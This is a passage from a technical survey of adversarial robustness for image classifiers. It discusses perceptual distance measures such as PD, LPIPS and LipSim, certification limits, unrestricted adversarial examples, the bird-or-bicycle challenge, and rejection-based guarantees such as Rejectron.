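Their definition starts with an ideal version. A direction u (a pattern of pixel changes with L2 length 1) is unsafe at x if a long enough step along it changes the true class. Let g(x, u) be the length at which the class first changes. The threat of a change δ is the largest value of

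⟨δ, u⟩ / g(x, u)

over all unsafe directions, or 0 if every value is negative. Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ reaches along u. Any change that alters the true class has a threat above 1, so a perfect classifier is robust to every change with a threat of up to 1.

Only the labelling oracle could supply g, so the practical version uses training images. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues select 50 images from each class, treat the direction from x to each selected image of another class as unsafe, and assume that the class changes halfway there. If x̃ is such an image and v = x̃ − x, the formula becomes

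PD(x, δ) = the largest value of 2⟨δ, v⟩ / ‖v‖² over all selected x̃,

again with 0 as the minimum. With 1,000 classes, that means 49,950 directions for each picture.

As an example with two-pixel images, let x be (0.3, 0.3), and let A at (0.7, 0.3) and B at (0.3, 0.9) be training images from other classes. The four changes in the table all have an L2 size of 0.25.

| Change δ | Value for A | Value for B | Threat |
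|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0), towards A | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| (0, 0.25), towards B | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| (0.15, 0.20), between the two | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| (−0.25, 0), away from A | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 1, only the first change counts as unsafe. Muthukumar and colleagues call this dependence on direction "anisotropy". The threat also depends on the starting picture, a property they call "locality". The change (0.25, 0) has a threat of only 0.83 when it starts from (0.1, 0.3), because A is further away.

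### Results on ImageNet

To test PD on photographs, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, and counted all of these changes as safe. For unsafe changes, they replaced a picture with a photograph of another class. They compared PD with the norms and with DreamSim, a distance that combines three large image networks and is fitted to human similarity choices.

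No L∞ limit worked, because many corruptions change some pixel as much as switching to a completely different photograph does. With either PD or DreamSim, a single limit could exclude the unsafe changes and admit most of the corruptions. These results are averages over many pictures, so they don't show how often either measure is wrong about a single picture. The next table gives the values for one photograph of a lionfish, with the corruptions at high strength.

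| Change | L∞ | PD | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Limit used in the study | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

PD does well on noise, probably because random pixel changes point in no particular direction and so hardly move an image towards any other photograph. It does worse on brightness, where the value of 1.41 is a false alarm by Muthukumar and colleagues' own definition. Brightening changes all the pixels in the same direction, which also moves the image towards every brighter photograph. Setting a range for the brightness shift would handle this case better.

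The unsafe changes were also easy to recognise, since each replaced the whole picture. A smaller change of class can go undetected. By the formula, a change has a threat of at most 1 exactly when the altered picture is at least as close to x, in plain L2 distance, as to any selected image of another class. Turning a goldfinch into a pineapple took an L2 change of 19 in the earlier example. That change would therefore count as safe under PD unless one of the selected images lay within 38 of the goldfinch picture. At 224 by 224 pixels, two pictures 38 apart differ by about a tenth of the brightness range at a typical pixel, and unrelated photographs usually differ by much more.

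The same fact casts doubt on the goal of Muthukumar and colleagues, who write that one should hope for classifiers that are robust up to a threat of 1. A classifier that reached this goal on all 50,000 selected images would have to give every picture the class of the selected image nearest to it in L2 distance, because the picture lies in that image's permitted set. This is a poor way to classify photographs. The theorem about perfect classifiers holds for the ideal version of PD but does not carry over to the practical one.

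PD also requires the class of x, because the unsafe directions lead to images of the other classes. A labelled test set provides that class, but a deployed classifier would have to use its own prediction.

So far, researchers have used PD only to measure attacks. Muthukumar and colleagues ran standard attacks on six ImageNet models with an L∞ limit of 16 brightness steps, then adjusted each altered picture until its PD threat was also at most 0.06. The best model's accuracy was 32%, compared with 25% without the PD limit. An attack that took PD into account from the start might push these accuracies lower. Verifiers can accept the linear inequalities that define the permitted set, but nobody has yet used the set for a certificate.

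### Learning a distance from human choices

PD uses class labels and no human ratings, whereas LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses human ratings instead of labels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human choices to build it, as described in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Each participant saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted copies, and picked the copy that looked closer to the original.

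LPIPS runs both pictures through a trained network, such as the image classifier AlexNet, and records the outputs of several layers. It rescales these outputs, subtracts one picture's from the other's, weights the differences and combines them into one number. The human choices determine only the weights on the differences. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a whole function to the choices instead, it did not generalise well to new kinds of distortion.

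The people whose judgments were used to fit LPIPS compared small image patches and were not asked what the images showed. LPIPS therefore measures how different two images look, not whether their class has changed. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that human similarity is a distance, because it depends on context. For example, a red circle resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape.

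### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to train classifiers. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, searches within a set LPIPS distance of each training image for a version that the classifier gets badly wrong, then trains the classifier to label it correctly. They left out the weights fitted to human choices because the unweighted distance also agrees well with human judgment.

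To check this on attacked pictures, they showed participants an original and an altered copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This correlation is between averages for groups of pictures, so it is weaker evidence about any single pair.

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a classifier that could resist attacks not used in its training. They tested on 100 ImageNet classes and counted a picture as correctly classified only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five kinds of attack: L∞ changes, L2 changes, changes to the JPEG encoding, slight warping and recolouring. Their method reached 32.5% accuracy without training on any of these attacks, compared with 12.3% for training against L2 changes and 0.5% for training against L∞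 changes. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network.

At the time this was the best result against unseen attacks. But the same network was far from robust inside the LPIPS ball it had trained for, where the strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. The method also gives no certificate, because its search for the worst picture is approximate.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found a weakness in LPIPS that matters more for labels. They studied CIFAR-10 pictures with L∞ changes of up to 16 brightness steps, where some altered pictures keep their class and others start to lose it, such as a frog that looks partly like a deer. LPIPS did not separate the two groups when computed with an ordinary AlexNet, but it did when computed with a network trained to resist attacks. They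 used the second version to generate training attacks meant to keep the original class, again without a certificate.

### An attacker who fools the judge as well

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is always unsound when it relies on a second network to measure similarity, because an attacker can fool both that network and the classifier with the same change.

The judge may rate two pictures as far apart when people see no difference, so the altered picture falls outside S(x) and the certificate doesn't cover it. It may also rate two pictures as close when people see different classes, and then the certificate guarantees a wrong answer for at least one of them. In both cases the proof is still correct for the set that the judge defines, but not as a statement about what people see.

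The first kind of error is easy to produce. *LipSim* reports an attack on DreamSim, tested on human choices like those behind LPIPS, where people picked which of two variants looked more like a reference picture. DreamSim agreed with them on 96.2% of the unaltered test examples, on 46.3% after an L2 change of 0.5 to the reference picture, and on less than 1% after a change of 2. In another test, on 500 ImageNet pictures, an L2 change of 1 raised the average DreamSim distance between a picture and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6. A change of that size averages less than one brightness step per value.

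### Distances with a provable bound

LipSim is a reply to this objection. It is a similarity network built so that small pixel changes cannot move its distance much. The network turns a picture x into an embedding e(x) of length 1, and the distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Each layer is limited so that an L2 change of size ‖δ‖ to the picture moves the embedding by at most ‖δ‖. It follows that

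|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖

for any second picture y. If two pictures are 0.30 apart, no L2 change of up to 0.1 to one of them can take the distance below 0.20 or above 0.40.

DreamSim's networks have no such limit, so LipSim trains a new network to imitate DreamSim and then refines it on human choices. For each choice between two variants, LipSim gives a certified radius, which is the difference between the variants' distances from the reference picture, divided by the distance between the variants' embeddings. If the variants are 0.20 and 0.30 from the reference and their embeddings are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.10/0.5, or 0.2. This requires no random sampling, and Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate based on a known Lipschitz constant needs only one run of the model.

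LipSim matched people's choices 85.6% of the time, about ten percentage points less than DreamSim. Its choices were both correct and certified 62.9% of the time for L2 changes of up to 0.14, 35.4% for 0.28 and 11.2% for 0.42. Under a direct attack with changes of up to 0.5, LipSim matched people's choices 82.9% of the time, so loose bounds probably account for most of the missing certificates.

This is a real certificate, but it applies to the distance rather than to a classifier. It would suit a system that looks for copies of known pictures. If the system flags everything within a distance of 0.3, an attacker has to change an exact copy by at least 0.3 in L2 to get it past the system.

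The bound establishes much less about human perception. A network that gave every picture the same embedding would satisfy it, so the evidence that LipSim resembles human judgment is the 85.6% measured on one test set. The bound also depends on the L2 size of the change. The one-pixel shift of a sharp edge described earlier has an L2 size of about 5.7, but LipSim's distance can never exceed 2, so the bound rules out no possible distance for this shift.

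LipSim's limit stops similar pictures from having very different embeddings, but a cat and a dog can still have nearly the same one. To certify a classifier over a LipSim ball around x, a verifier would have to cover every picture whose embedding is close to that of x, however much its pixels differ from those of x.

Center smoothing, an older approach, certifies existing distances by sampling noisy copies. According to *LipSim*, center smoothing gives very loose bounds for perceptual distances. Its proof requires the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), which these distances generally violate.

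Distances without a proof of robustness can agree much better with people. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, trained CLIP's image network to keep its embeddings stable under L∞ attacks. For one version of CLIP, this raised agreement with human choices from 85.1% to 91.1%. Under L∞ changes of up to 4 brightness steps, agreement rose from zero to 71.8%. Croce and colleagues question whether LipSim is practical, given its lower agreement on unaltered pictures. But their own distance has no certificate, so a stronger attack could lower the 71.8%.

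A newer certificate, from *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), does cover a classifier. It applies to tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and are not specific to images. Each input has an embedding that depends on its path through the trees, and a score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. As with the certificates for CLIP embeddings described earlier, a large enough margin protects the decision, which cannot change while the embedding moves by less than m/‖w‖, where m is the score's margin and w is the list of weights. The paper warns that this is not the same as robustness to L_p changes of the input.

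Both kinds of certificate are easy to obtain because the distance and the classifier use the same embedding. For images, this shared embedding also leaves the certificates fully open to the objection of Mangal and colleagues, because a faint pixel change can move the embedding outside the certified ball and change the predicted class.

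## Guarantees without a perturbation set

The guarantees described so far all start from a set of altered images, whether it comes from a formula, a generator or measurements of people. Two other proposals, a public contest with human judges and a theorem about a learning algorithm, need no such set. Both let an attacker submit any image, and both let the model decline to answer, so it doesn't have to be right about every image. Neither tries to certify the whole label-preserving set, which would amount to proving the classifier perfect.

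### Attackers who need not be subtle

The main argument for dropping the perturbation set is that real attackers would ignore it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they can use and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered picture from the original | none found |
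| The content of a given picture must survive | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| The input must look innocent | a banned person passing guards and a face-recognition camera |
| The input must carry a certain kind of content | spam |
| No limit | unlocking a stolen phone that scans faces |

People who stream a match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Some attackers benefit from changes that are hard to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues found no real product for which attackers strictly needed them. In their best-known example, a faint pattern on a stop sign meant to fool a self-driving car takes expertise to design and may not work in every light, while anyone can knock the sign over.

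An attacker may be able to fool a model without altering any pictures, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. The paper calls this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary pictures make it easier. For example, the perceptual adversarial training described earlier reduces the average number of pictures an attacker has to try from about nine to about four. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that the right balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a robust model was worth its lower ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

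Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest MNIST network of the time, which its designers had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels at least a short distance from the digit's strokes, the network failed on every image. They then drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle. This attack uses no knowledge of the network and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

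### Digits generated from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, went further and generated images from scratch. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x that people can classify and for which the classifier's label f(x) differs from the human label O(x). Because there is no original image whose label could carry over, people have to judge each generated image.

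The generator takes a latent point and a digit, such as 3, and draws that digit. The attack adjusts the latent point until the target network misclassifies the image. A second classifier checks that the image still resembles a 3, and a penalty keeps the latent point near a random starting point so that the images vary.

The targets included two MNIST networks with certificates for L∞ changes of up to 0.1. For each network, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images meant to show each digit, all of which the network misclassified. Five paid workers labelled each image, and the majority vote set its label. On ordinary MNIST digits, this vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. It matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made for one network and 88.8% of those made for the other. The rate was lowest for 1s, at 48.3% and 57.3%.

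The paper compares the 88.8% with that network's certificate, which guarantees that small changes can fool it on at most 5.8% of images. But the 88.8% measures something different. It is the share of readable digits among images that had already fooled the network, so it doesn't show how often the search succeeds. Still, nearly 8,900 readable digits fooled a certified network. This doesn't contradict the certificates, which cover only small changes to given digits.

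Generated digits can be readable and still look artificial. When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time. Many of the images also fooled only the network they were made for. Those that fooled one robustly trained network lowered the stronger certified network's accuracy only from 98.2% to 84.3%.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, September 2018) announced a contest for models that make no confident mistakes. Attackers could use any kind of image, including photographs, 3D renderings, edited pictures and generated images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out the rules. For each image, a model outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker breaks the model by finding a single image that it labels "bird"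 and all the human judges call a bicycle, or the reverse.

At least three people judge each submitted image, saying separately whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. An image counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. "Definitely yes" means the judge is confident no other judge would answer "no". The bird or bicycle must also fill at least half of the image, be complete and unobstructed, and be real rather than a toy or painting.

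These rules exclude a bird riding a bicycle and nearly every other picture that people might dispute. They also exclude many pictures that matter in practice, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car, which a self-driving car has to recognise.

To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers would test them on a private set of clean images. A model had to label at least 80% of these and make no mistakes. It could abstain on any other image, so a model that recognised only typical photographs and abstained on everything else could win.

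The contest had two stages. The warm-up used fixed attacks: 1,000 images with small L∞ changes, 1,000 with rotations and shifts, and 100 with L2 changes. A defence can stop fixed attacks without making the model any better at telling birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues showed this with a defence that adds a little random noise to the picture and rounds the model's scores to 0 or 1. It stops both pixel attacks, because one relies on a steady boundary between the classes and the other on scores that change gradually.

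In the second stage, defenders would publish their models in full, and a review board would put small prizes on the most promising ones. Each team of attackers could submit up to ten images a day, and defenders could appeal against the judges' labels. The first model to survive for 90 days would earn half the prize money.

Surviving the 90 days would have been strong evidence that a model was robust, though not a proof. Attackers had the model on their own computers, so they could run it on a million ordinary bird photographs and submit one that it misclassified as a bicycle. A model would need an error rate of around one in a million just to withstand this version of the test set attack. But a model could also have lasted 90 days because few people tried to break it.

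The contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the warm-up results. Models could leave out a fifth of the pictures, and all three in the table scored 100% on clean pictures.

| Model | Submitted | Rotations and shifts | L∞ changes | L2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
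| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the last of these entries, the organisers wrote that they were checking it and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the page that dates this notice to April 2020, and lists the last code change in September 2020. The full contest apparently never opened, so the perfect score covers only the three fixed attacks.

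### Rejecting inputs on which good rules disagree

The theorem relies on an assumption about the true labels instead of on human judges. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that receives two batches of n inputs. The training batch is labeled and comes from ordinary conditions. The test batch is unlabeled, and an attacker who knows the trained classifier may have replaced any number of its inputs with anything. The learner returns a classifier h and a description of which inputs to reject.

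The true rule f, which the attacker cannot change, gives each input one of two labels. The theorem assumes that f belongs to a known class C of rules with limited complexity. The VC dimension d measures this complexity as the largest number of points that the rules in C can divide into two groups in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval can contain either, both or neither of two points, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

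Abstaining would not be enough if the learner judged each input separately, because an attacker who found one accepted mistake could fill the test batch with copies of it. The algorithm, Rejectron, therefore uses the whole batch:

1. Choose a rule h from C that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the other rules in C that fit them all, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
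3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to classify whatever remains.

The limit on errors holds because the true rule f fits the training labels and is therefore always a candidate in step 2. The algorithm does not need to identify which candidate is f. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

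The algorithm also rejects few ordinary inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a training input, because all the candidate rules agree on those. New ordinary inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so if a few rules from C describe the rejected region and no training input lies in it, few new ordinary inputs are likely to fall there.

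### Intervals on a line

Suppose each input is a number from 0 to 100, and the true rule labels it positive if it lies between two unknown numbers, a and b. The positive training inputs run from 40 to 60, and the nearest negative ones are 30 and 75. Every interval that fits these labels makes 50 positive and 90 negative. But 35 and 70 could each be positive or negative, since the true interval may be as short as 40 to 60 or nearly as long as 30 to 75.

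Rejecting every input between 30 and 40 and between 60 and 75 would prevent all errors. With 1,000 test inputs and ε at 1%, Rejectron rejects the inputs in those two gaps only if there are more than ten of them. Otherwise it accepts them, and at most ten answers can be wrong.

The case with no positive training examples is harder. Suppose 999 training inputs are all negative. This leaves 1,000 gaps between and beside them, and the true interval may lie in any one of these gaps. A learner without the test batch can either reject every input that falls in a gap, which is almost every new input, or call everything negative. If it calls everything negative, an attacker who knows the interval can choose every test input from inside it, and the learner will misclassify them all.

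Rejectron uses the test batch to find the gaps that each contain more than 1% of the test inputs. There can be at most 99 of these. It rejects the crowded part of each one and classifies everything else as negative. Since the true interval lies in a single gap, at most ten of the 1,000 test inputs get a wrong answer. If new ordinary inputs are equally likely to fall in any gap, at most about a tenth of them fall in the crowded gaps. An attacker can raise this share by putting many test inputs in the widest gaps.

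### What the bounds allow

For any class C with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, two shares are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

One is the share of the test batch that the learner accepts and gets wrong. The other is the share of the original test inputs, before the attacker replaced any, that the learner's rule rejects. The next table gives the bound for δ = 1%.

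| VC dimension d | Inputs in each batch, n | Bound on each share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20.5% |

Halving the bound takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower limit that shrinks with √(d/n) for some classes, so no algorithm can do much better on those. Choosing a smaller ε lowers the limit on errors but raises the limit on rejections. In the first row, lowering the limit on errors to 1% raises the limit on rejected ordinary inputs to 57%.

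This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for a single picture. In the first row, up to 763 of the 10,000 answers may be wrong. An attacker who replaced only 500 inputs could get all 500 accepted with the wrong class, and the theorem would still hold. The guarantee helps an operator limit the total damage from many hostile images, but it doesn't protect any particular decision.

The learner has no fixed limit on how much of the test batch it may reject, because it may have to reject everything the attacker supplied. In the first row, if the attacker replaced 30% of the inputs, the learner could reject up to 37.6% of the batch.

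### Applying the theorem to photographs

For photographs, f would have to be the labelling oracle, and some rule in C would have to agree with people on every test image, including the attacker's. A class of large neural networks might contain such a rule, but the class would have a very large VC dimension. If that dimension, d, were one million, a bound of 1% would require about 800 billion labelled pictures and as many unlabelled ones. The bound assumes the worst case, so a real system might need far fewer pictures, but with fewer it would have no guarantee.

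If even the best rule in C is wrong on a share η of both ordinary and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that limit is about 3.5%, which is higher than the best rule's own error rate.

Step 2 is another obstacle, since it requires finding the best-fitting rule in the whole class, which nobody knows how to do reliably for neural networks. Later work has produced complete, efficient algorithms for classes far simpler than image classifiers. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first such algorithms for rules such as halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds another for the same setting, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions.

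Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version, without a proof, on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half of the test batch was ordinary. For the other half, they repeated one misclassified image of each letter 3,000 times with a slight change to a single pixel. They then trained a second network to tell training images from test images, and rejected whatever it clearly identified as coming from the test batch. With a suitable threshold, this gave few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that judges each image separately, rejected only 24% of the batch, although half of it consisted of these altered images.

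In a second test, capital letters replaced the hostile images, and the method rejected mostly capitals. Goldwasser and colleagues count this as a success, and under the theorem it is one, because the training data had no capitals. But anyone who can read "a" can read "A", so the method rejected thousands of harmless images because they were unusual. A classifier trained on daylight photographs could likewise reject every night scene without violating the theorem.

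Rejections can also affect some groups of people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method when the training data leaves out some groups, as in classifying faces by gender. They recommend collecting better data instead, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

The learner also needs the whole test batch before it can answer. That suits a website that checks its uploads every night. It could also help a hospital detect a cluster of unusual lung scans, as at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, even if late. It would not work for a self-driving car, which can't wait for 10,000 pictures before braking.

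### Learning from an attack procedure

In the middle case between a known perturbation set and no set at all, the set exists but the learner doesn't know it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that can only query an attack procedure and whose models never abstain.

The simplest case uses the perfect attack oracle, which finds a successful attack whenever one exists. The learner runs the oracle on each training image in turn and corrects its rule after each successful attack. It repeats this until a full pass through the images produces no successful attack.

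The number of corrections depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of mistakes an attacker can force on the best possible learner when it is given the right answer after each mistake. For example, if the rules have the form "positive if brighter than t", with 256 possible values of t, a good learner can halve the remaining possibilities with every mistake, so it makes at most eight mistakes. With 100 training images, it needs at most 900 queries.

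If t can be any real number, an attacker can cause mistakes indefinitely by choosing brightness levels inside the remaining range. Montasser and colleagues prove that learning with a perfect oracle is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This excludes intervals on a continuous line, which Rejectron can handle. Where their method works, however, the model always answers, so an attacker cannot force it to reject a harmless image.

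The oracle is hard to obtain. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to program the perturbation set into it, and that a perfect attack is generally impractical to compute even for simple sets. They therefore also consider imperfect attack procedures, which may miss mistakes. The guarantee then covers only future attacks by the same procedure, and only if the procedure doesn't adapt to the new model. In a third version, the learner faces a live attacker and limits the total number of successful attacks, provided it learns of each success and the true label.

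People could serve as the imperfect procedure, like the researcher who altered MNIST digits in an image editor. No one would have to write down which changes preserve the class, because the people making the changes would judge that as they worked. But the guarantee would cover only attacks that the same people, working in the same way, would find. Their time would also limit what the model could learn. Even a rule with a single brightness threshold would take 900 queries, or 150 hours at ten minutes per attempt.
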